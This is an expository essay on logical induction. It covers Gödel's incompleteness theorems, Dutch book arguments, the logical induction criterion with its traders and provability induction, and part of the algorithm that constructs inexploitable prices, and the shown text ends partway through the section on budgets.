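# Logical induction: beliefs as market prices, and what they say about undecidable sentences

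## Undecidable sentences and the difficulty of giving them probabilities

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited time to think should assign probabilities to mathematical statements. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the reasoner's probability for a statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Prices are good if no trader with limited computing power can keep exploiting them for profit. If someone eventually proves or refutes the statement, it is clear what the share was worth. But any reasonable set of axioms leaves some statements that can be neither proved nor refuted from them. It is harder to say what a share in one of those should cost, and whether its price means anything. Both questions rest on some logic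 from the 1930s.

### What a theory leaves undecided

A formal theory consists of axioms in an exact language and everything that follows from them by fixed rules. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has a symbol for zero, a symbol for "the next number after", signs for addition and multiplication, and the usual logical words (not, and, or, if, for every number, for some number). A few axioms specify how these operations behave. The rest are instances of induction: if 0 has a property, and the number after any number with the property also has it, then every number has it. PA has one such axiom for each property its language can express, so it has infinitely many axioms. A computer can still check whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given string of sentences is a correct proof, so a program can list all the theorems of PA by working through every possible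 proof.

A sentence is provable if it appears on that list and refutable if its negation does. PA proves that 7 is prime and refutes the claim that 8 is. A sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes is independent of PA, or undecidable in PA. The words "in PA" matter because adding an independent sentence to PA as a new axiom gives a theory that proves it. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and everything below assumes that PA is consistent.

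Kurt Gödel found independent sentences by giving every sentence and every proof a code number. Claims about proofs then turn into claims about numbers. In particular, arithmetic has a formula Prov(x) that holds of exactly the code numbers of PA's theorems; it amounts to "some number codes a proof of the sentence with code x". The other tool is the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x) with one open place, there is a sentence D such that PA proves

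D ↔ A(⌜D⌝),

where ⌜D⌝ is the code number of D.

The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* is short. Putting a numeral into the open place of a formula is a mechanical operation, so arithmetic can express it. Let B(x) be the formula "the sentence that results from putting the numeral x into formula number x has property A". Let k be the code number of B(x), and let D be the sentence B(k). D amounts to the claim that the result of putting k into formula number k has property A. Formula number k is B(x), so that result is B(k), which is D itself. PA can verify this calculation, so PA proves that D is equivalent to the claim that D has property A.

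Logicians often describe such a D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* cautions against relying on this phrase, because the lemma guarantees only that D and A(⌜D⌝) have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning.

Applied to the property "is not provable in PA", the lemma gives a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of PA, for which PA proves G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). If PA proved G, the proof would have a code number, and PA could verify that this number codes a proof of G. PA would then prove Prov(⌜G⌝), which is equivalent to ¬G, so PA would be inconsistent. If PA proved ¬G instead, it would prove that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving of each particular number that it does not. PA could do this without contradicting itself, but its claim that such a number exists would be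 false. Ruling this out takes a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, called 1-consistency. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser found a more elaborate sentence for which consistency is enough. The result is the first incompleteness theorem, which says that every consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic has independent sentences. Adding new axioms does not change this, because the same argument applies to the enlarged theory.

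The second incompleteness theorem concerns the sentence Con(PA), "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1". The first half of the argument above can be formalized in PA, and PA proves that Con(PA) and G are equivalent. Since PA does not prove G, it does not prove Con(PA) either. In general, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency.

Independence also occurs in ordinary mathematics, not just in artificial-looking sentences like these. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved, by methods that go beyond PA, that every sequence of numbers of a certain easily described kind eventually reaches 0. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this result.

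The diagonal lemma also implies Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. Suppose there were a formula True(x) such that PA proves True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. The lemma, applied to the property "is not true", gives a liar sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝). But PA also proves True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, so it proves L ↔ ¬L and is inconsistent. A similar argument shows that no formula of arithmetic, whatever PA can prove about it, holds of exactly the codes of the true sentences. Arithmetic therefore cannot define a probability that gives 1 to the true sentences and 0 to the false ones, since that would define truth. Arithmetic does have a formula for "provable in PA", so the provable sentences are not exactly the true ones. Gödel first reached incompleteness this way, and later found a version that does not use the notion of truth.

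### Models and completions

A model of PA is any structure in which all of PA's axioms hold. The standard model is the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and "true" without qualification means true in that model. If PA is consistent, no ordinary number codes a proof of 0 = 1, so Con(PA) is true.

There are other models. If a theory does not prove a sentence φ, then adding ¬φ to it produces no contradiction, since a contradiction would amount to a proof of φ. PA does not prove Con(PA), so PA together with ¬Con(PA) is consistent, and every consistent theory has a model. Some element of that model must satisfy the formula "x encodes a proof of 0 = 1". It cannot be 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number, because for each of these numbers PA proves that it does not encode such a proof. It must therefore be an extra element, larger than all the ordinary numbers. Logicians call models with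 extra elements non-standard, and no list of axioms that a computer could produce excludes them.

Every model makes each sentence either true or false, so the sentences true in a given model of PA form a completion of PA, which is a consistent extension that proves or refutes every sentence. The standard model yields the completion called true arithmetic, and a model of PA in which ¬Con(PA) is true yields a different one. If a sentence φ is independent of PA, then PA is consistent with both φ and ¬φ, so some completions contain φ and others contain ¬φ. Every completion contains all the theorems of PA and none of the sentences PA refutes.

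No program can list a completion of PA, because by Gödel's first theorem any consistent extension that a program can list leaves something undecided. How far out of reach the completions are depends on what we let a computer do. A function is computable if some program can take any input, work out the value and stop. The classic example of an uncomputable function is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program does this correctly in every case. If one did, someone could write a second program that uses the first to check whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite.

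An algorithm can still guess whether a program halts. On day n, it runs the program for n steps and answers "it halts" if the program has stopped and "it runs forever" if it has not. If the program stops at step 5,000, the guess is wrong until day 5,000 and right from then on. If the program never stops, the guess is right from the first day. The guesses therefore always converge to the truth, but no computable rule can give a day by which the guess is final for every program, because such a rule would solve the halting problem. A function is limit-computable, or Δ2, if an algorithm's guesses converge in this way to its value on every input.

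At least one completion of PA is limit-computable, meaning that a computable process can converge, sentence by sentence, on a complete and consistent set of answers about arithmetic. The process goes through all sentences in a fixed order and accepts each one unless it contradicts PA together with the sentences accepted before it, in which case it accepts the negation. It searches for a contradiction and assumes there is none until it finds one. Once its guesses about earlier sentences have settled, its guess about the next sentence changes at most once more. Some of the answers it converges on must be false, because every limit-computable set of sentences can be defined by a formula of arithmetic, and by Tarski's theorem the set of true sentences cannot.

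### Why coherence demands omniscience

Probabilities assigned to sentences of arithmetic are usually required to be coherent. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, reduces coherence to three rules: logical truths get probability 1, equivalent sentences get the same probability, and the probability of φ is the probability of "φ and ψ" plus the probability of "φ and not ψ". A reasoner who accepts PA must also give probability 1 to everything PA proves.

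Yuan credits the logician Haim Gaifman with a theorem that connects these rules to a lottery in which each ticket is a completion of PA. A coherent probability for φ is the chance of drawing a ticket on which φ is true, and every coherent assignment comes from some such lottery. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) also describes coherence this way.

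A theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) is true in every model of PA, so a coherent reasoner must give it probability 1 from the start, even if its shortest proof is too long to read in a lifetime. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate it with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, because a provable statement follows from any statement. A consequence cannot be less probable than what it follows from, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not calculated the digit would more sensibly give the claim a probability of 1/10, then revise it after doing the calculation. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, covers revisions after a new observation, such as seeing how a coin landed, but not revisions that come only from thinking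 for longer.

A well-known argument for coherence, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, makes it hard to simply excuse limited reasoners from it. The argument treats a person's probability for a statement as the price at which they are willing to buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who assigns probability 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its negation. That person will pay $1.02 for a pair of bets of which exactly one pays $1, and so loses two cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. A person can be sold a Dutch book exactly when their prices are incoherent, which is supposed to show that incoherence is irrational.

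The Dutch book argument is too strict for mathematics, because it counts a reasoner as irrational merely for not knowing a proof. Suppose a reasoner prices a sentence at 60 cents and a bookie has found a proof of it. The bookie buys a share, which pays $1 in every model of the theory, and makes 40 cents without risk. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that the bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner does not.

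A bookie with inside information about a horse race also beats the customers, but nobody calls them irrational for it. The classical argument separates this case from the bet on the theorem because the customer at the races wins in some possible outcome, while the person betting on the theorem wins in none. By that test, someone who has not yet found a proof is as irrational as someone who pays $1.02 for $1. This is hard to accept, because the person who overpays could see the mistake by adding two numbers, while the other might need a century of mathematics.

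According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a looser form of coherence for limited reasoners. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another in 1967, along with a weaker Dutch book test. Eells found faults in Hacking's solution but also wanted a weaker test. One natural suggestion is to require a consequence to be at least as probable as its premise only once somebody has proved that it follows. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this doesn't specify what the probabilities should be before the proof arrives, when a reasoner needs them. They propose a Dutch book test that limits how much computing the bookies can do.

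### Not yet decided and never decided

Two kinds of uncertainty have come up so far, and they are easy to confuse. The first concerns sentences that the theory decides but the reasoner has not yet seen decided, such as those about the digit of π. The digit is the same on every ticket in the lottery, so coherence requires certainty about it, and the reasoner is uncertain only because it lacks time.

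The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, was the most famous example until recently. Garrabrant and colleagues opened their 2016 paper with it, saying there was "quite a bit of evidence" for it but no proof. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, produced a computer-checked proof on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis had always been a theorem of the axioms used in that proof, which are stronger than PA's. Mathematicians who were nearly sure of it in October were still uncertain, and a coherent probability based on those axioms could not have represented that uncertainty.

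The other kind of uncertainty concerns sentences that the theory never decides, such as Con(PA) for PA. A coherent probability for such a sentence can lie strictly between 0 and 1, because the sentence is true in some models of the theory and false in others. Yuan describes a coherent probability over PA as uncertainty about which of its models is the "true" natural numbers. To a limited reasoner, proving more theorems of PA may seem to narrow the range of models, but the remaining models will never all agree on Con(PA).

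No general method can determine whether a sentence is provable in PA, refutable in PA or independent of it. If a program could list the independent sentences, one could run it alongside a program that lists the theorems, and together they would eventually classify every sentence. That would give a mechanical test for being a theorem of PA, and no such test exists.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report from September, describes a proof of a weaker statement, in which the two numbers need only have an odd number of prime factors each. The conjecture itself was still open. As far as anyone knew then, PA might prove it, refute it or leave it undecided. Anyone who showed that PA leaves it undecided would also show that it is true, because if it were false, some even number would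 be a counterexample, and PA could confirm this by checking every pair of smaller primes.

For a reasoner whose beliefs are prices, decidable and undecidable sentences differ in whether bets on them are ever settled. A share in a claim about a digit of π pays $1 or becomes worthless when the calculation finishes. If bets are settled only by PA's theorems, a share in Con(PA) is never settled, and someone holding a share in an open conjecture may have no way to find out whether it ever will be.

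## The logical induction criterion

A Dutch book test that limits the bookies' computing power needs exact rules for what the reasoner's prices are, which theorems are available on a given day, what a bookie may do and when a bookie has won. Garrabrant and colleagues supply these rules by treating the reasoner as a market that posts a price for every sentence each day, and the bookies as traders, programs that buy and sell at those prices.

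### Prices, theorems and plausible worlds

A pricing is a computable function that gives every sentence of the language a fraction between 0 and 1. A market is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, …, one for each day, and Pₙ(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day n. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.75, a trader can buy or sell shares in φ that day for 75 cents each, and the reasoner's probability for φ is 75%.

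A reasoner's beliefs can be laid out in a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, and the reasoner fills in one column a day. This separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. For example, most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but have to count when there are many more ones. The spreadsheet would include the answer for the longer sum only after they had counted.

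A deductive process runs alongside the market. It is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing the one before. In the standard example for PA, Dₙ consists of all theorems that have a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem eventually appears, but one whose shortest proof has a billion characters first appears on day one billion. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database.

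On any day most sentences are still unsettled, so the value of a trader's shares depends on which of them turn out to be true. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and respects the logical connectives, so that, for example, "φ and ψ" is true exactly when φ and ψ are both true. If Dₙ contains "φ or ψ" and nothing else that bears on either sentence, then of the four ways to assign truth values to φ and ψ, three occur in plausible worlds: those that make at least one of the two true. If the process later releases "not φ", then φ is false and ψ is true in every world that is still plausible.

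A plausible world only has to be consistent with Dₙ under the rules for connectives like "and", "or", "not" and "if", which treat a sentence that begins "for every number" as a single block. It can therefore make "every number has property F" true and "7 has property F" false until the process releases the axiom of logic that connects them. The standard is this low because a computer has to be able to apply it. A truth table shows whether a pattern of truth values for finitely many sentences fits Dₙ, but no program can determine in general whether such a pattern fits all of PA. The process removes more worlds over time, and the worlds that survive every day are exactly the completions of PA.

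### Traders

A trader's order for one day is a sum of terms of the form

ξ · (φ − Pₙ(φ)),

each of which means "buy ξ shares of φ at today's price". The φ in brackets stands for the share, which is worth 1 or 0 dollars depending on the world, and Pₙ(φ) is the money paid for it. A negative ξ means selling. Suppose φ costs 40 cents today and ψ costs 30 cents. An order to buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ is

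3(φ − 0.40) − 2(ψ − 0.30) = 3φ − 2ψ − 0.60.

The trader pays a net 60 cents for the order. The order gains 40 cents in a world where both sentences are true and $2.40 in a world where only φ is true. It loses $2.60 if only ψ is true and 60 cents if neither is.

The number ξ can also be given by a formula that depends on prices up to and including today's. Garrabrant and colleagues allow formulas built from prices and fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two values, and dividing in a restricted way that rules out division by zero. For instance, max(0, P₆(φ) − P₇(ψ)) is 0.3 if φ cost 50 cents on day 6 and ψ costs 20 cents on day 7, and it is 0 if φ's price was the lower of the two.

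Such formulas let a trader profit from a pricing mistake without knowing what the sentences are about. One strategy compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", then buys the cheaper and sells the more expensive in proportion to the gap. If the gap is 10 cents, it buys a tenth of a share of one, sells a tenth of a share of the other, and makes one cent. The profit is certain because the two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world.

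A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program, given n, writes out the strategy for day n within a number of steps set by a fixed polynomial in n, such as n³ or 50n⁷. Such a trader can compute for longer each day, but it cannot, for example, search every string of n characters for a proof, because the number of strings grows exponentially. It may therefore lag well behind the deductive process and be unable to determine on day n which theorems Dₙ contains.

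### Exploiting a market

To assess a trader, one adds up all its trades so far and values the total, cash included, in every world that is plausible that day. Write W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for the value in world W of everything the trader has bought and sold through day n. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day and W is any world plausible on day n }

is bounded below but not above. In other words, there is a fixed limit to how far in the red the trader could be on any day, and no limit to how far ahead it could be.

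Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and a trader that buys one share every day. Suppose the theorem enters the deductive process on day 10. Until then, it is false in some plausible worlds, where the trader's shares are worthless.

| Day | Shares held | Money spent | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
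| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $500.00 | $500.00 | $500.00 |

From day 10 on, every plausible world values each share at $1, including those bought earlier. The trader's net worth has passed its lowest point, −$4.50, and rises by 50 cents a day without end. If the theorem enters on day t instead, the lowest point is −(t − 1)/2 dollars. That loss could be enormous if the proof is long, but it is still bounded, so the trader exploits the market.

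The lower bound excludes traders that win only by taking ever larger risks. Suppose the price of an undecided sentence keeps rising and falling. A trader buys 10 shares when the price is low and sells them when it is high, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. It profits every time, but before each sale there is a plausible world in which the sentence is false and the whole batch is worthless. Its possible losses therefore have no limit, so it does not exploit the market. A trader that buys and sells one share at a time at the same prices does exploit the market.

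The upper bound applies to plausible gains, which a trader can have even if no bet has paid out. This matters most for undecidable sentences, because the plausible worlds never all agree on them.

### Why trades must vary continuously with prices

A trading formula can use only continuous operations, so a tiny change in price can produce only a tiny change in the order. This rules out the strategy "buy one share if the price is below 50 cents, otherwise sell one", because the order jumps from buying to selling at 50 cents.

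The restriction is needed because some sentences are about the market's own prices. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence χ that PA proves equivalent to "the price of χ on day n is below 50 cents". The market is computable, so PA can prove what the price was and therefore prove or disprove χ. A share of χ is worth $1 if the price was below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader with the forbidden strategy would therefore gain at least 50 cents whatever the price. It could then wait for the deductive process to settle χ and repeat the trade with a similar sentence about a later day. If such strategies were allowed, every market would be exploitable, so no market could meet the criterion.

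A continuous strategy cannot do this. Suppose a trader buys one share of χ at 49 cents or less, sells one at 51 cents or more, and moves smoothly from buying to selling in between. At 50 cents it does nothing, so a market that sets that price loses nothing to it. Any continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another has a price in between at which it does not trade. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as letting the trader see prices only with limited precision. They also argue that a market with accurate beliefs about itself needs some such restriction.

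The restriction usually limits traders very little, because a steep ramp has nearly the same effect as a jump. A trader designed to sell a share whenever the price exceeds 70 cents can instead sell nothing at 70 cents or below, half a share at 70.5 cents and a full share at 71 cents or above. Many of the arguments below are easier to follow with jumps, which the full proofs replace with ramps.

### The criterion and the Dutch book

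A market meets the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor and prove that a computable one exists for every deductive process. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) summarizes the criterion as the requirement that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit.

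The classical Dutch book test is much stricter, because any bookie's guaranteed profit counts against the prices. Under the logical induction criterion, a single profit of any size does not matter. The bookie who has a proof of φ can buy one share for 60 cents, and the market may still be a logical inductor. But if the market kept selling φ at that price, the bookie could buy a share every day and gain without limit. The price must therefore approach $1, though the criterion does not specify how quickly.

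The limit on computing power has a similar effect. Any particular fact, however hard to discover, is written into some trader's program. But no program can have infinitely many separate facts written into it, so to keep winning, a trader needs either an efficient method that keeps finding new mistakes or a mistake that the market never corrects. The criterion requires that no trader be able to exploit the reasoner in either way.

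Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is changed to zero. Roughly, this is because a day's trading involves a finite number of shares, so one terrible day can cost the market only a finite amount. The criterion therefore does not constrain the price of any particular sentence on any particular day. A logical inductor can assign probability zero to Goldbach's conjecture on day 23 for no reason, as long as it does not keep making mistakes that an efficient trader can profit from.

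The physicist Matt Leifer disagrees that the classical test needed replacing. When Aaronson (2016) recommended the logical induction paper on his blog, in *Stuff That's Happened*, Leifer replied in the comments that it solves a pseudo-problem. He reads the Dutch book argument as forbidding only bets that the person *believes* are sure to lose. Mathematicians who bet against an unproved theorem don't believe their bets are sure to lose, so on this reading they are not irrational, and rationality doesn't require logical omniscience.

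Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, answered in the same thread that this is close to Hacking's weaker test and shares a weakness that Eells had pointed out. It penalizes people only for conflicts with what they already know, so it gives them no incentive to learn anything new. Someone who never tried to prove anything could pass this test forever but could not satisfy the logical induction criterion, which requires prices to keep up with every efficient trader.

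Leifer also denied that all rational people must accept inductive reasoning. Benson-Tilsen replied that logic, unlike the empirical world, provides an objective standard for judging reasoners, namely which statements are provable and which are refutable. This is a good answer for sentences that the theory decides, but it provides no standard for undecidable sentences.

### Patterns among theorems

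The criterion has strong consequences for decidable sentences, even though it allows any finite number of errors. Consider an efficiently computable sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, which means that a program can write down φₙ in polynomial time, however long φₙ takes to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues show that in any logical inductor

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows.

They call this provability induction. If the sentences are all refutable instead, the prices approach 0.

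"Logical Induction" gives the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although PA cannot prove this for all inputs at once. For each particular input n, PA can prove that the output is 0, 1 or 2 by running the program. Suppose the deductive process doesn't reach that proof until day 2ⁿ. The claim about input 100 is then not proved until day 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number. But the claims are easy to write down, so provability induction applies. For large enough n, the market gives the nth claim a price close to 1 on day n, and its lead over the deductive process grows without limit.

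The proof shows how a trader would profit if this failed. Suppose Pₙ(φₙ) fell below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader waits for such a day and buys one share of that day's sentence. Before buying again, it waits, however long that takes, until the deductive process has proved the sentence and the share is worth $1 in every plausible world. Each round earns at least 10 cents, and the trader never has more than one unsettled share, so it never risks more than 90 cents. Since the rounds never stop, its profit has no limit, and it exploits the market. The same argument works for any threshold below $1, so the prices must converge to $1.

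The trader has to detect when its share has been settled without exceeding its computing limit. Each day it spends a limited number of steps rechecking the output of the deductive process from earlier days, and it treats the sentence as open until a check finishes. It may find a proof long after the proof appeared. This delays the next purchase but does no harm, because the trader has no deadline.

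Provability induction compares the nth sentence with the nth day, but it also covers faster schedules. If a program can efficiently list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, another can efficiently list only the sentences at square positions, φ₁, φ₄, φ₉ and so on. Provability induction applies to this second list too, so the market must also become nearly sure of the n²th sentence by day n. The same holds for any polynomial speed. "1 + 1 = 2" is another special case, in which the sequence repeats the same theorem every day.

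Logical inductors also learn relations between sentences that they cannot yet decide. Suppose a program efficiently lists groups of ten sentences, and PA proves of each group that exactly one of the ten is true. For example, a group could be the claims that a certain digit of π is 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for large n, the ten prices in the nth group add up to nearly $1 on day n, as coherence requires. If they kept adding up to 90 cents, a trader could buy one share of each sentence and make 10 cents per group, because exactly one share would pay $1. The trader wouldn't need to know which digit was right.

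### The price of an unpredictable digit

Provability induction does not help when some sentences in a sequence are true, others are false, and no efficient method can tell which. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of digits of π too far out to calculate in time. Their nth sentence states that the digit at position Ack(n, n) is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The sentence is short because it describes the position by a formula. PA decides it, so its price eventually goes to $0 or $1. Until then, a sensible price would be about 10 cents.

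To derive this, they first define what it means for a sequence to look random to a limited reasoner. Let θᵢ be 1 if the ith sentence is a theorem and 0 if it is refutable. A weighting assigns each sentence a number wᵢ between 0 and 1, with an infinite total, and so picks out some sentences for attention. It may depend continuously on past and present prices, but an efficient program must be able to write down the rule. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such weighting,

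(w₁θ₁ + … + wₙθₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p as n grows.

A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if no efficient rule for choosing sentences from it picks ones that are true more or less often than p in the long run. Whether a sequence is pseudorandom therefore depends on how much computing the rules can use.

If a sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, then Pₙ(φₙ) converges to p. Suppose p is 10% and the market keeps offering shares at 7 cents or less. A trader buys them at those prices, again keeping no more than one unsettled share in total. Its purchases define a weighting, so by assumption about 10% of the shares it buys pay out. For every 1,000 shares, it spends at most $70 and receives about $100. An unlucky start can cause only a limited loss, because the frequency has to settle at 10%. If the market kept overpricing the shares, a trader could profit by selling them.

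Provability induction follows as a corollary. Any selection from a sequence of theorems contains only true sentences, so the sequence counts as pseudorandom with frequency 1, and its prices must converge to 1.

This recovers the probability of 1/10 that a coherent reasoner could not assign. But the result assumes that no efficient rule based on the prices can predict these digits of π even slightly better than chance. If such a rule existed, a trader could use it to make money from a flat price of 10 cents, and a logical inductor's prices would have to change. So 10% is the right price only for a reasoner that has no better way to predict the digits.

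### Polynomial time and missing deadlines

The criterion's restriction to polynomial-time traders can look arbitrary. It admits a trader that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps on day n, although no real computer could finish the work for day 2, but excludes one that needs 1.0001ⁿ steps, which would be fast for the first hundred thousand days.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they chose polynomial time for convenience. Polynomial-time programs can be combined and sped up without leaving the class, which simplifies the proofs. For example, a program that lists φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on can be sped up to list φ₁, φ₄, φ₉ and so on. In their shorter 2017 paper, they describe polynomial time as "not crucial to the definition". A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would produce inductors that recognize fewer patterns but take less time to run. The method needs only a way to list the traders and a way to list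 the theorems.

This answer works, but it replaces a single standard of good reasoning about mathematics with a family of standards, one for each class of traders. A market that traders using n² steps can't exploit may still be exploitable by one using n³, so whether its prices count as reasonable depends on which class of traders we choose.

A more serious complaint is that the criterion guarantees only long-run behavior. Provability induction guarantees that the market will eventually price each day's theorem near 1, but it gives no bound on how long this takes. Mistakes on finitely many days don't affect whether a market meets the criterion, so no finite record of prices, even one covering a thousand years, can show that a market fails it.

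Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for a logical inductor over a theory like PA, no computable rule can take any theorem and any margin and give a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. If such a rule existed, one could test whether φ is a theorem by searching for a proof while computing φ's price each day and checking it against the days the rule gives for smaller and smaller margins. If φ is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it is not, its price converges to something below $1, as they prove separately, so it eventually falls outside some margin after the day the rule gives for it. This procedure would decide whether any sentence is a theorem, which no algorithm can do for such a theory.

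The argument rules out a single rule for setting deadlines that covers every theorem, but useful deadlines could still exist for particular kinds of pattern, such as claims about a simple program's output. The paper does not provide any, and it leaves the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as an open problem.

Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compare it to the theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff's ideal predictor weighs every computable hypothesis about a sequence, favouring the simpler ones, and no computer can run it. Its basic scheme of consulting many experts, rewarding those that predict well and penalizing complexity is nevertheless common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope their scheme will be useful in the same way. Unlike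 Solomonoff's predictor, a logical inductor can run on a computer, however slowly.

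## How inexploitable prices are computed

A logical inductor has to set prices that no efficient trader can exploit, even a trader whose orders depend on those same prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this is possible by giving an algorithm, LIA, that does it. LIA has three parts. MarketMaker sets prices from which one given trader can gain almost nothing. Budgeter limits how much a trader can lose. TradingFirm merges all the efficient traders, each on a budget, into one large trader, and MarketMaker sets its prices against that trader.

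### Prices against a single trader

The right prices depend on the trader's order, which itself depends on the prices. But MarketMaker has the trader's formula for the day, so it can compute the order at any prices and search for prices at which the order is harmless.

Suppose a single sentence has price V, one strategy demands 0.7 − V shares, and another demands 2(0.4 − V), where a negative demand means selling. Together they demand 1.5 − 3V shares, which is zero at V = 0.5. At that price the first buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2, so a trader that combines the two holds no shares and gains nothing. If a strategy instead buys one share at every price, no price brings its demand to zero. MarketMaker then sets the price at $1, and the trader can't profit because a share is never worth more than $1.

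With many sentences, the demand for each can depend on the prices of all the others. The fixed point lemma guarantees that suitable prices still exist: for every trading strategy, there are prices at which it gains nothing in any world. The proof uses a rule for adjusting prices. If T(φ) is the number of shares of φ that the trader would buy at the current prices V, the rule changes the price of φ to

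max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(φ))).

The rule raises a price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Shares and dollars are different units, but only the direction of the change matters.

By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous rule that sends each point of a cube to a point of the same cube leaves at least one point unmoved. The possible prices of m sentences form an m-dimensional cube, and the adjustment rule is continuous because trading formulas are, so the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. If the trader buys φ at those prices, the price of φ must already be $1, since otherwise the rule would raise it. If the trader sells φ, the price must be $0, so it gives shares away for nothing. The trader can't gain in either case, whatever the truth value of φ, and adding up its trades over all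 sentences proves the lemma.

The prices the lemma provides need not be unique. For the trader that profits from any gap between the prices of φ and "not not φ", the adjustment rule swaps the two prices, so it leaves them unchanged exactly when they are equal, whatever their level. For example, both could be 10 cents or both could be 90 cents.

Brouwer's theorem does not provide a way to find the prices either. Repeating the adjustment can fail even in the first example, where a starting price of 0.40 moves to 0.70, then 0.10, then 1, and then alternates between 0 and 1. The balancing price may also be irrational, but a logical inductor's prices must be fractions. For example, a strategy that demands 1 − 2V² shares stops trading at V = 0.7071…, the square root of one half.

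MarketMaker therefore uses an approximation. On day n it needs prices at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Fractions close enough to the exact solution meet this condition, because the trader's gain varies continuously with the prices. MarketMaker goes through a list of all possible pricings and stops at the first that passes. Each test takes finite time, because only the truth values of the sentences in the trader's order matter. On day 10 the limit is about a tenth of a cent. For the strategy 1 − 2V², a price of 0.70 fails, because the trader would gain 0.6 cents if the sentence were true, but 0.707 passes.

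The daily limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to $1, so the trader's total gain stays below $1 forever. This holds in every world, including worlds where 1 + 1 is not 2, because MarketMaker does not use the deductive process. The algorithm uses the theorems in Budgeter instead.

### Budgets

Prices that prevent a group of traders from profiting overall may still let one member profit. If one trader gains $1 a day and another loses $2 a day, the two together lose $1 a day. The losing trader has to be stopped before MarketMaker will correct the mistake that the first is profiting from.

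Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars. Each day it calculates how much of the budget the trader has left in each plausible world and how much the day's order would lose there. If the order would lose more than is left in any of these worlds, Budgeter shrinks it. Suppose the budget is $5, the trader is $3 down in some plausible world, and today's order would lose another $4 in that world. Budgeter halves the order so that it loses only the remaining $2. Once the trader's original orders would have used up the budget in a plausible world, Budgeter blocks all its later trades. The possible loss depends on today's prices, which MarketMaker has not yet set, so Budgeter expresses the shrinking as a formula in those prices, using only the continuous operations that traders may use.

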